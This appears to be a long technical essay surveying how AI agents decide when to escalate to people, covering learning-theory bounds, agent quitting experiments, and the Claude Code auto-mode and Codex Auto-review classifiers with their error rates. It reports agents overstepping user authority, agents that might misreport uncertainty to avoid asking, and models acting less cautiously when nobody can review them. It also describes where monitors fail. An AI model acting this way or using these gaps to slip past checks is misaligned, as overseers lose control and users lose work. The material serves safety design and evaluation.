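$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \in O\Big(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big) \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] \in O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\big(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\big)\Big)$$

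*T* is the number of steps, *d* measures the complexity of the policy class, *D* is the largest distance between two situations, and σ is smaller when situations cluster more. The *O* notation omits constant factors.

The number of questions keeps growing with the length of the run, but more slowly than the number of steps. With *n* = 1 and all other factors left out, a run of a million steps needs 100,000 questions (10% of steps), and a run of a billion needs about 32 million (3%). The agent also uses the planned length of the run to set its distance test. Small errors have more chances to add up in a longer run, so the agent needs a stricter definition of "familiar".

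Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and goes their own way, so an early wrong turn counts against the agent for the rest of the run. The proof exploits the fact that the agent never observes the risks. The earlier guarantee therefore holds for every possible definition of catastrophe at once, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would probably not have gone". An agent that avoids all of these has to visit roughly the same states as the mentor, and its average reward per step approaches the mentor's. The follow-up also needs fewer questions. For a million steps, with the other factors again left out, the shares are:

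| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten numbers, getting down to 10% would take 10²² steps even under the newer bound, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could avoid many of the questions. The bounds are also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor causes a catastrophe in 5% of runs, the agent may too. I would treat the result as a proof that safe learning with fewer and fewer questions is possible in principle, but it gives no usable estimate of how many questions a real agent would need.

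### Detecting unfamiliar situations in practice

The proofs assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an agent recognises unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right-hand wall, and it ran past the coin when the coin was somewhere else.

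Trinh and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained on such levels, acted as the mentor. The first agent asked the mentor for an action whenever an uncertainty score passed a threshold. The researchers compared different scores, with the agent asking for help on the same share of steps for each.

Asking for help improved results, but the agent mostly asked too late. When it used scores based on how unsure it was about its next action to decide when to ask, it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Detectors trained to spot unusual images did better. Asking at random steps beat all the scores based on the agent's actions and did about as well as the detectors, probably because random requests also come early in the level.

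Trinh and colleagues then trained two rules for asking for help directly on the test levels, which a designer normally could not do. Both performed far better than every other method, which showed that the other methods' choices about when to ask could be much improved. The rule given the image asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The rule given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the internal representation did not include the coin. The agent had never needed to locate the coin during training, so a detector using this representation could not detect that the coin had moved.

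Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a newer version of the experiment in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Again, the elaborate detectors did no better than choosing levels at random. The best method was to ask with the same small probability at every step. At 1% per step, the agent has an 18% chance of asking in a level that it finishes in 20 steps and a 63% chance in one that lasts 100. Most of the questions therefore come in levels where the agent is stuck.

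Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that quickly deletes the wrong files would probably finish before the heuristic made it ask for help. The experiments cover a narrow kind of change, a small object in a new place, and detectors may do better with larger changes. But many dangerous changes are also small, such as one wrong digit in an account number.

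### Letting a language model quit

An agent that manages someone's email or bank account may have no expert on call. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler fallback, quitting the task. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test environment in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. In each task, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

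Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely. It could gather information first if that was safe. In the paper's Bitcoin illustration, the baseline agent sends the money to the first address. The agent that may quit notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. Only the agent that must quit stops and asks which address to use.

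A language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, and the strict instructions raised it by 0.40 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models, as these results for the strict instructions show:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
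| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The models that responded most lost more helpfulness. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful.

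Part of the safety gain comes from the grading, because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full score of 3, even if it quits at once. Claude 4 Sonnet's result is still impressive, because it quit nearly three quarters of the tasks and was almost as helpful as before. It had therefore probably been doing those tasks badly.

But every task contained a trap, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the agents would quit harmless tasks. In daily use, such false alarms could reduce helpfulness by far more than 0.03. The safety grade also covers only the agent's tool calls, so it probably doesn't count the harm of stopping halfway, such as leaving a shop closed in the middle of a database move. Bonagiri and colleagues describe quitting as a coarse response and suggest that agents should learn to choose between quitting, asking for clarification and requesting permission.

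### Weighing an error against a question

Taken literally, an instruction to stop unless harm can be ruled out would cover almost everything an agent does. A cost rule is more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is correct, *c*ₑ the cost of an error and *c*_q the cost of a question. The agent should ask when the expected cost of acting is higher than the cost of asking:

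$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c_q}{c_e}$$

If an error carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident. At 85% confidence, the average penalty for acting is 1.5, so asking has the lower penalty. At 95%, the average penalty for acting is 0.5, so the agent should act.

The penalty for asking a question plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in an intervention budget. If more decisions fall below the 90% threshold than the available reviewers can handle, designers can raise the penalty to 2, which lowers the threshold to 80%.

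This rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes the helper's reliability, although the helper there is a stronger language model and not a person. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the agent should ask at its last opportunity when

$$p < q-\frac{c_q}{c_e}$$

With the same costs, the threshold falls from 90% to 85% if the helper is right 95% of the time, and to 70% if the helper is right 80% of the time. As in the earlier principle, the agent compares its proposed action with the fallback, which here is a helper who answers questions.

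Before that last opportunity, it may be better for the agent to wait than to ask. Shaikh treats the decision as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent can work a little longer and see whether its confidence rises or falls. The extra evidence may make the question unnecessary. Waiting makes sense while an agent is only drafting an answer. Once it is changing files or moving money, each further step may do damage, so it should finish waiting before the first irreversible action.

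The threshold should also depend on the action. If wrongly deleting the customer database is 1,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% confident that deletion is right. To check whether a model is right that often, designers would need about 3,000 comparable decisions without an error. Few will have that much evidence, so it is simpler and safer for the agent to ask every time before the most harmful actions.

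### How language models apply the cost rule

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models weigh these costs sensibly. Eight models, two from each of four families, predicted recorded human decisions in four main tasks: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a separate check.

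With each case, the model received a hint about how predictable the outcome was, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model predicted the outcome, then decided whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy, and estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

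Under the cost rule, each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a question. The last column gives that ratio:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |
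| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |

A model with a threshold above 100% would be expected to escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. The models had no information about the costs in these trials, so no threshold is wrong in itself, but the size of the differences within a model family matters. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that upgraded from nano to mini could lose most of its escalations without changing its instructions. The thresholds are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted to curves that sometimes went up and down.

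DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it believed itself to be. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97% depending on the model, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in about two thirds of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one set of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one set of Wikipedia comments. Someone using a model for just one of these tasks therefore can't rely on its average calibration.

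They then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and let them reason at greater length before deciding. The results show the share of decisions to act or escalate that matched the cost rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 65% |
| Stated costs | 64% | 76% |
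| Extended thinking | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Extended thinking improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and stating the costs had little effect without extended thinking. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately, perhaps because its reasoning cannot be switched off completely. Even with both changes, Qwen made the wrong choice in 21% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 13%. The results with extended thinking are less certain because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

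Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, work out the chance of error, multiply it by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes at six cost ratios from 2 to 50. It was also right every time on the film task, which they had left out of training.

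Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. That is good enough when the penalty for an error is 50 times the penalty for a question, because almost any realistic estimate then leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, only 48% to 68% of decisions were right. The training therefore taught the model to apply the penalty rule to a given probability, which is useful, but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, as it would have to in most real tasks, which come without a hint.

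### What can go wrong when the agent decides

Self-escalation depends on calibrated confidence, and overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence when a mistake is much worse than a question. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a mistake and 1 for a question, an agent that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 92% of the time will act, for an average penalty of 2 instead of 1 for asking. An agent that is right 95% of the time but believes it is right 85% of the time will ask, for a penalty of 1 instead of an average of 0.5 for acting. Shaikh proves that the excess penalty of a self-escalating agent is limited by how well calibrated its estimates are, and argues that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule. The agent does worst when it is confidently wrong, because it then has no reason to ask.

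The agent also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and how much of a burden asking for help would be. Someone has to tell it that a folder holds the only copy of the accounts, or that the person who answers questions is asleep. A single ratio of harm to burden in the instructions can't cover both cases, and a model that estimates them itself may be as wrong about them as about its own accuracy.

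Finally, the agent must be willing to ask. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" in models that have permission to quit but seldom use it. Training can make this worse if designers penalise each question to protect people's time. A model may then learn to report more confidence instead of making better decisions, much as a learned policy can exploit gaps in a switching rule. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its designers didn't intend, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He sees asking for help as part of training, where the agent is uncertain about its goal and has a reason to find out more, rather than as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. This seems fair, but it means a company cannot treat an agent's questions as evidence that the agent is safe.

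These weaknesses also make a budget written into the prompt much weaker than one enforced by a program outside the model. The same strict instructions produced quit rates from 0% to 72%, so designers cannot set a rate by describing it. Another problem with a prompt like "ask about no more than 1% of your actions" is that the model usually has access only to its own conversation, so if a hundred copies are running at once, each has no count of the questions the others have asked.

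A program that sits between the agent and its tools can count the questions from all copies of the agent. It can also hold every payment above a certain amount, however confident the model is, and it keeps doing so when the company switches models. An error in the model's judgement then no longer disables the check on that judgement.

The outside program also has a weakness, because it has no access to the agent's uncertainty. If it checks only the amount, it can't distinguish a transfer to the wrong Bitcoin address from a transfer to the right one. A separate classifier that judges actions may catch some of these cases, but often only the agent has read the note with the two addresses. Limiting the number of questions also doesn't make them better. The CoinRun agents asked equally often but got very different results.

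Designers should therefore enforce the mandatory escalations and the overall limit outside the model, and let the agent decide when to ask additional questions. They should keep the reserve described earlier for mandatory escalations, so that trivial questions can't use it up. Once the budget is spent, they shouldn't just tell the model that it has no questions left, because it might pick one of the two addresses and send the money.

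## Recognising risky actions that no rule defines

A program outside the model can hold every payment above a fixed amount, because an amount is easy to check. Most of the harm a software agent can do is harder to specify. A simulator can detect a collision from the positions of two cars alone. But when an agent deletes a file, the disk looks the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted.

Shields and safety critics both depend on someone identifying violations first. For a software agent, whether an action is a violation depends on the action itself, the state, and what the user has asked for and agreed to. Designers could in principle restore a formal definition by treating the whole conversation as part of the state, but checking for violations would then require interpreting ordinary language.

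### Deleting old branches

Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. A branch is a separate line of work in that repository, and a team usually shares its branches through a server. Once someone has merged a branch into the main version, the branch is only clutter. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the branch "checkout-page" from the server:

| | Harmless version | Harmful version |
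|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Delete checkout-page from the server, it's merged" | "Clean up old branches" |
| Work on the branch | All of it is in the main version | Three weeks of a colleague's unfinished work |
| If the deletion is a mistake | Anyone can recreate the branch | The work is lost unless someone has a copy |

The agent issues the same command in both versions. The colleague is invented, but the vague request comes from an incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In that incident, the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

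Whether an action is authorised does not determine whether it is harmful. If the user asks the agent to delete a specific branch but has forgotten about the unfinished work on it, they have authorised a harmful deletion. If the request is vague but everything on the branch is already merged, the agent exceeds its authority by deleting it, but nobody loses any work. People could reasonably disagree about whether a switching rule should intervene in these two cases.

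### Lists, properties and judgement

The simplest rule is a list of commands that the agent may always run or never run. Its results are consistent, and anyone can check it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A ban makes sense for commands that can do enormous damage and that the agent seldom needs.

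But a list of commands can't distinguish between the two branch deletions, because their text is identical. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. The command "make clean && make" normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but each project defines what "clean" removes. In one of the paper's two workspaces, it removes only temporary files, while in the other it removes the source code and its entire history.

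People also write very permissive lists when they get tired of approving commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had one allowing a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything, so allowing the interpreter permits nearly as much as allowing every shell command.

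Designers can instead test properties of the action. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, a test of how agents respond to risk, use six:

- how harmful the action's direct output is
- how many people or things it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it afterwards

Reversibility alone distinguishes the two branch deletions, and a program can check it with little computation by looking for unmerged work. Properties like reversibility also apply to commands that nobody thought to list, but they don't show what the user has authorised. Sending an email is irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions would block every email the user asked for. Reading a colleague's private notes changes nothing on the disk, but the user may never have agreed to it.

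A third approach is to give a language model the request and the proposed action and ask whether the request covers the action. The model can then tell the two branch deletions apart even if nobody has checked for unmerged work, because the requests differ. However, it may judge similar cases differently, and its errors have no proven limit. For this reason, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is unconvinced by model-based protection. He prefers a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

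A sandbox is more dependable for the actions it covers. But the branches in the example are on a server outside the sandbox, so it would have to allow both deletions or block both. The two main coding agents therefore combine the approaches, using fixed rules for clear cases and a model for the rest.

### The order of checks in auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026 and began making the default in August, a second model called the classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order of checks, with some exceptions at each step:

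1. The program applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question to the user. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. Changes to certain protected files do not.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
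4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason.

In the version Anthropic's engineers describe, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions the first flagged and can clear them.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the agent's actions, which could include hostile instructions from a file or web page. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

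Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the explanations and results made it do worse on a test set of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user would approve. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. This is good evidence that the definition of a violation has to include the user's request.

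Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the program checks whether any unsaved work exists and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a push (an upload of code to a server) is public or private, because code that is routinely pushed to a private destination can be a leak if it goes to a public one.

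The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise deleting a whole batch. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the particular branch, and the approval normally covers one action. These rules correctly handle both branch deletions in the table. They probably don't help a user who names the branch but has forgotten the unfinished work on it, because that approval is clear.

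Users can also tighten the rules. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads this instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

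The default rules are policy choices and can change. When Willison examined them in March 2026, they blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch because such pushes bypass review by colleagues. The current defaults allow these pushes. They are no safer than they were in March, so Anthropic has presumably changed its view of what users want.

### A count budget for blocked actions

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude also receives an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. The user normally doesn't have to do anything, but if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Users can't change either limit.

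This is a hard count budget for interventions. When it runs out in auto mode, the action waits and a person takes over, so the system becomes more cautious. The earlier game experiments had the opposite result, because once the assistant had no overrides left, the user's action always stood, however bad it was.

The two limits deal with different problems. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of each other. The chance that it wrongly blocks three given harmless actions in a row is then about 1 in 16 million, so three blocks in a row almost certainly have a common cause, such as an agent that keeps proposing the same thing or a classifier that lacks information about the company's systems. The limit of 20 matters mainly in long sessions, since false alarms alone would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to reach it.

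Sometimes there is no user to ask, such as when a script runs Claude Code overnight. The engineering post describes ending the process at that point. According to the current documentation, Claude instead keeps working without running the blocked action. Ending the process seems safer for an agent that repeatedly proposes dangerous actions, though stopping halfway can also do harm, as in the database move.

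### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed dangers | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed dangers | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. A false alarm usually requires only a retry, so Anthropic could have accepted more of them to catch more dangerous actions. But at a rate of 8.5%, there would be a false alarm roughly every 12 actions, and a session would soon use up its 20 blocks.

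The 17% is the most important figure and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic found that the classifier had more trouble judging consent than recognising danger. This fits the branch example, because deleting a shared branch is obviously risky but it is hard to tell whether the user agreed to it.

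These figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ. In August, Anthropic reported a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks designed with the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before it gave the classifier more information about the environment. It also reported that the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did. The rates can be much worse when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 81.0% of dangerous actions went ahead on deliberately ambiguous tasks. On the 160 actions the classifier itself judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

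Counts of blocked actions are poor evidence that a classifier works. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But if a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be largely false alarms, although one of its engineers said the blocks he encountered made sense.

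### OpenAI's approval system

OpenAI released a comparable system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewing model judges only the actions that would cross its boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use:

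- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- Codex found a safer alternative after 4 of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

The intervention rate was thus 0.07% and the escalation rate 0.03%. If a person had reviewed every request to leave the sandbox, the escalation rate would have been 7.2%. The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction in the reviewer's work, since it handles 93% of the actions without any judgement. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the system, advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient.

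In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but those cases were different and real, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which system is safer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of the agent's actions and can look up missing facts itself, although it rarely does. It could therefore check where the name "abc123" came from, but it is also more exposed to hostile text. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases.

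Codex and auto mode also set different limits on repeated blocks. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit counts only recent reviews, so old false alarms drop out. This seems better for long sessions than auto mode's total of 20, which a well-behaved agent will eventually reach. With a false-alarm rate near 1%, ten false alarms in 50 reviews would almost never happen by chance.

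### Running the command before judging it

A reviewer could judge a command more accurately if it knew what the command would do. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues presented Caper, which finds out by running it:

1. The program saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is in a sandbox without network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records which files change, which passwords or keys the command reads, and which connections it attempts.
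3. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the program keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

This resembles the braking test, which simulated an action before allowing it. The braking test required an equation of motion, whereas Caper needs only a copy of the workspace.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool belonging to the project would delete or overwrite an important file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. They gave one reviewing model different amounts of information:

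| Information for the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That fell to 3.9% (four tasks) when the reviewer predicted an action's effects and 7.8% (eight tasks) when it observed them, a difference too small to show that prediction prevents more harm. Observation alone reduced false alarms, because a reviewer that only predicts damage can't confirm it and so also blocks the matching harmless task. Providing the observed effects did not lengthen the median review, which took 3.2 seconds with them and 3.3 seconds without.

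On a separate set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. But Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, and both Caper and the classifier ran on an OpenAI model, not auto mode's usual one. The result is therefore better evidence for the general approach of observing effects than for either product's error rate.

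Caper also can't rehearse anything outside the sandbox. Deleting a branch from a server takes a network request, which Caper would record only as an attempted connection, so the report couldn't show that three weeks of work were about to disappear. For actions like this, the reviewer still has to rely on the request and on separate checks, such as whether the branch contains unmerged work.

### Tasks with and without a safe solution

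An agent that refuses every request never oversteps, so a test that counts only dangerous actions would give it a perfect score. AURA-Eval avoids this by pairing situations. Let *F* be the set of actions that would do what the user asked and *S* the set that would avoid the risk. In one version of each pair, at least one action is in both sets:

$$F \cap S \neq \varnothing$$

In the other version, the two sets have nothing in common, so the agent can't do the task safely.

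If a user wants all merged branches deleted, for example, the agent can check each branch and delete only the merged ones, so it doesn't need to refuse. If the user wants every old branch deleted and some contain unfinished work, the agent can't comply without losing that work. It should then warn the user, ask or suggest something else, and it could also reasonably refuse.

Shang and colleagues started with 157 recorded tasks in which nobody intended any harm. They cut each one off at a risky decision and created variations, for a total of 1,249 test cases, not all of them in pairs. They then asked 20 language models for the next step, and a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether it was safe. All three were also among the 20 models tested. When the researchers replaced the judge that came from a tested model's own developer, the share of steps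 judged safe changed by at most 2 percentage points. The unsafe rates were:

| Models | With a safe solution | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe solution existed. Frontier models rarely refused when a safe solution existed, so needless refusal does not explain their low unsafe rates. When no safe solution existed, their most common response was to propose an alternative, in 27% to 31% of cases.

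Open-weight models trained specifically for safety refused more often than other open-weight models when a safe solution existed. They were still unsafe in 24.5% to 47.5% of all cases, compared with 36.5% to 52.0% for general open-weight models and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B rarely refused anything, and often carried out requests that had no safe solution.

The labels are uncertain. When people judged 84 actions as safe or unsafe, they agreed with each other 89% of the time, and the judging models agreed with the human label 79% of the time. The sample deliberately included cases on which the models had disagreed, so the models are probably more accurate overall than in this sample. A gap between 6% and 30% is too large to be explained by judging errors, but the small differences between frontier models could be due to them.

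Shang and colleagues also changed one property of a situation at a time. Removing the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect made 45 of 86 decisions that had been safe in the original situation unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected did the same to only 14 of 78. In one case, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it once the user had authorised this in advance and was no longer available. The panel counted this as unsafe, presumably because the customers hadn't agreed.

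These models often became less cautious when nobody was there to catch their mistakes, when a careful agent would become more cautious. Designers who remove a confirmation step to save people's time therefore shouldn't expect the agent to compensate by being more careful, and should test the agent again without that step.

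## Calibrating the threshold for escalation to a person

A classifier can score how risky an agent's next action is, but someone must choose the score above which the action waits for a person. A score of 0.4 from a neural network rarely means a 40% chance of harm, so the scores alone are little help in making that choice. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that chooses such a threshold from labelled examples and keeps the average harm within a stated limit, even if the scores are poor estimates of probability.

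### From labelled actions to a threshold

Applied to an agent, conformal risk control works like this:

1. Designers collect *n* actions that the agent has proposed in ordinary use, and people label each one harmful or harmless. None of these actions may come from the data that trained the risk score.
2. A program gives each action its risk score.
3. For every possible threshold, the program counts *k*, the number of harmful actions with a score at or below it. These are the missed dangers, which the agent would have executed without asking.
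4. The program adds one to both numbers and checks the result against the limit α:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

5. It chooses the highest threshold that passes. Actions with higher scores wait for a person.

With 500 labelled actions and a limit of 2%, *k* can be at most 9, because 10/501 is just under 2% and 11/501 is over it. Suppose 30 of the 500 actions are harmful. The program sorts those 30 by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth lowest, leaving nine harmful actions below it. If 60 actions score above the threshold, 21 harmful and 39 harmless, the agent will escalate about 12% of its actions, and about two thirds of those escalations will be false alarms.

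The added one stands for the agent's next action, which has no label yet. Suppose we knew its label and chose the highest threshold that let through at most 10 harmful actions out of all 501. If the order of the actions carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the 501. The chance that it is one of the harmful actions let through is then at most 10/501. The real rule counts the next action as harmful because its label is unknown, so its threshold is never higher than this one, and the chance of harm is no greater.

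The correction also sets a minimum amount of data. With 48 labelled actions, the corrected fraction is at least 1/49, or 2.04%, even if no harmful action gets through. A 2% limit therefore needs at least 49 labelled actions, and with fewer the agent has to escalate everything. A limit of 0.01% needs at least 9,999, which is one more reason to escalate the most damaging kinds of action every time.

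*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee averages over both the labelled data and the next action, so it does not cap the harm rate at the single threshold a designer gets by calibrating once. With 500 independent labelled actions, the true harm rate at that threshold could easily be from 1.0% to 3.3%, with about a 46% chance of exceeding 2%. Designers who want to be 95% confident of staying below 2% can let through only 4 harmful actions in that set instead of 9. They would also need at least 149 labelled actions, even if no harmful action got through.

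A 2% limit is therefore more a forecast of the harm rate than a ceiling on it. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same pattern when they set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. The share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

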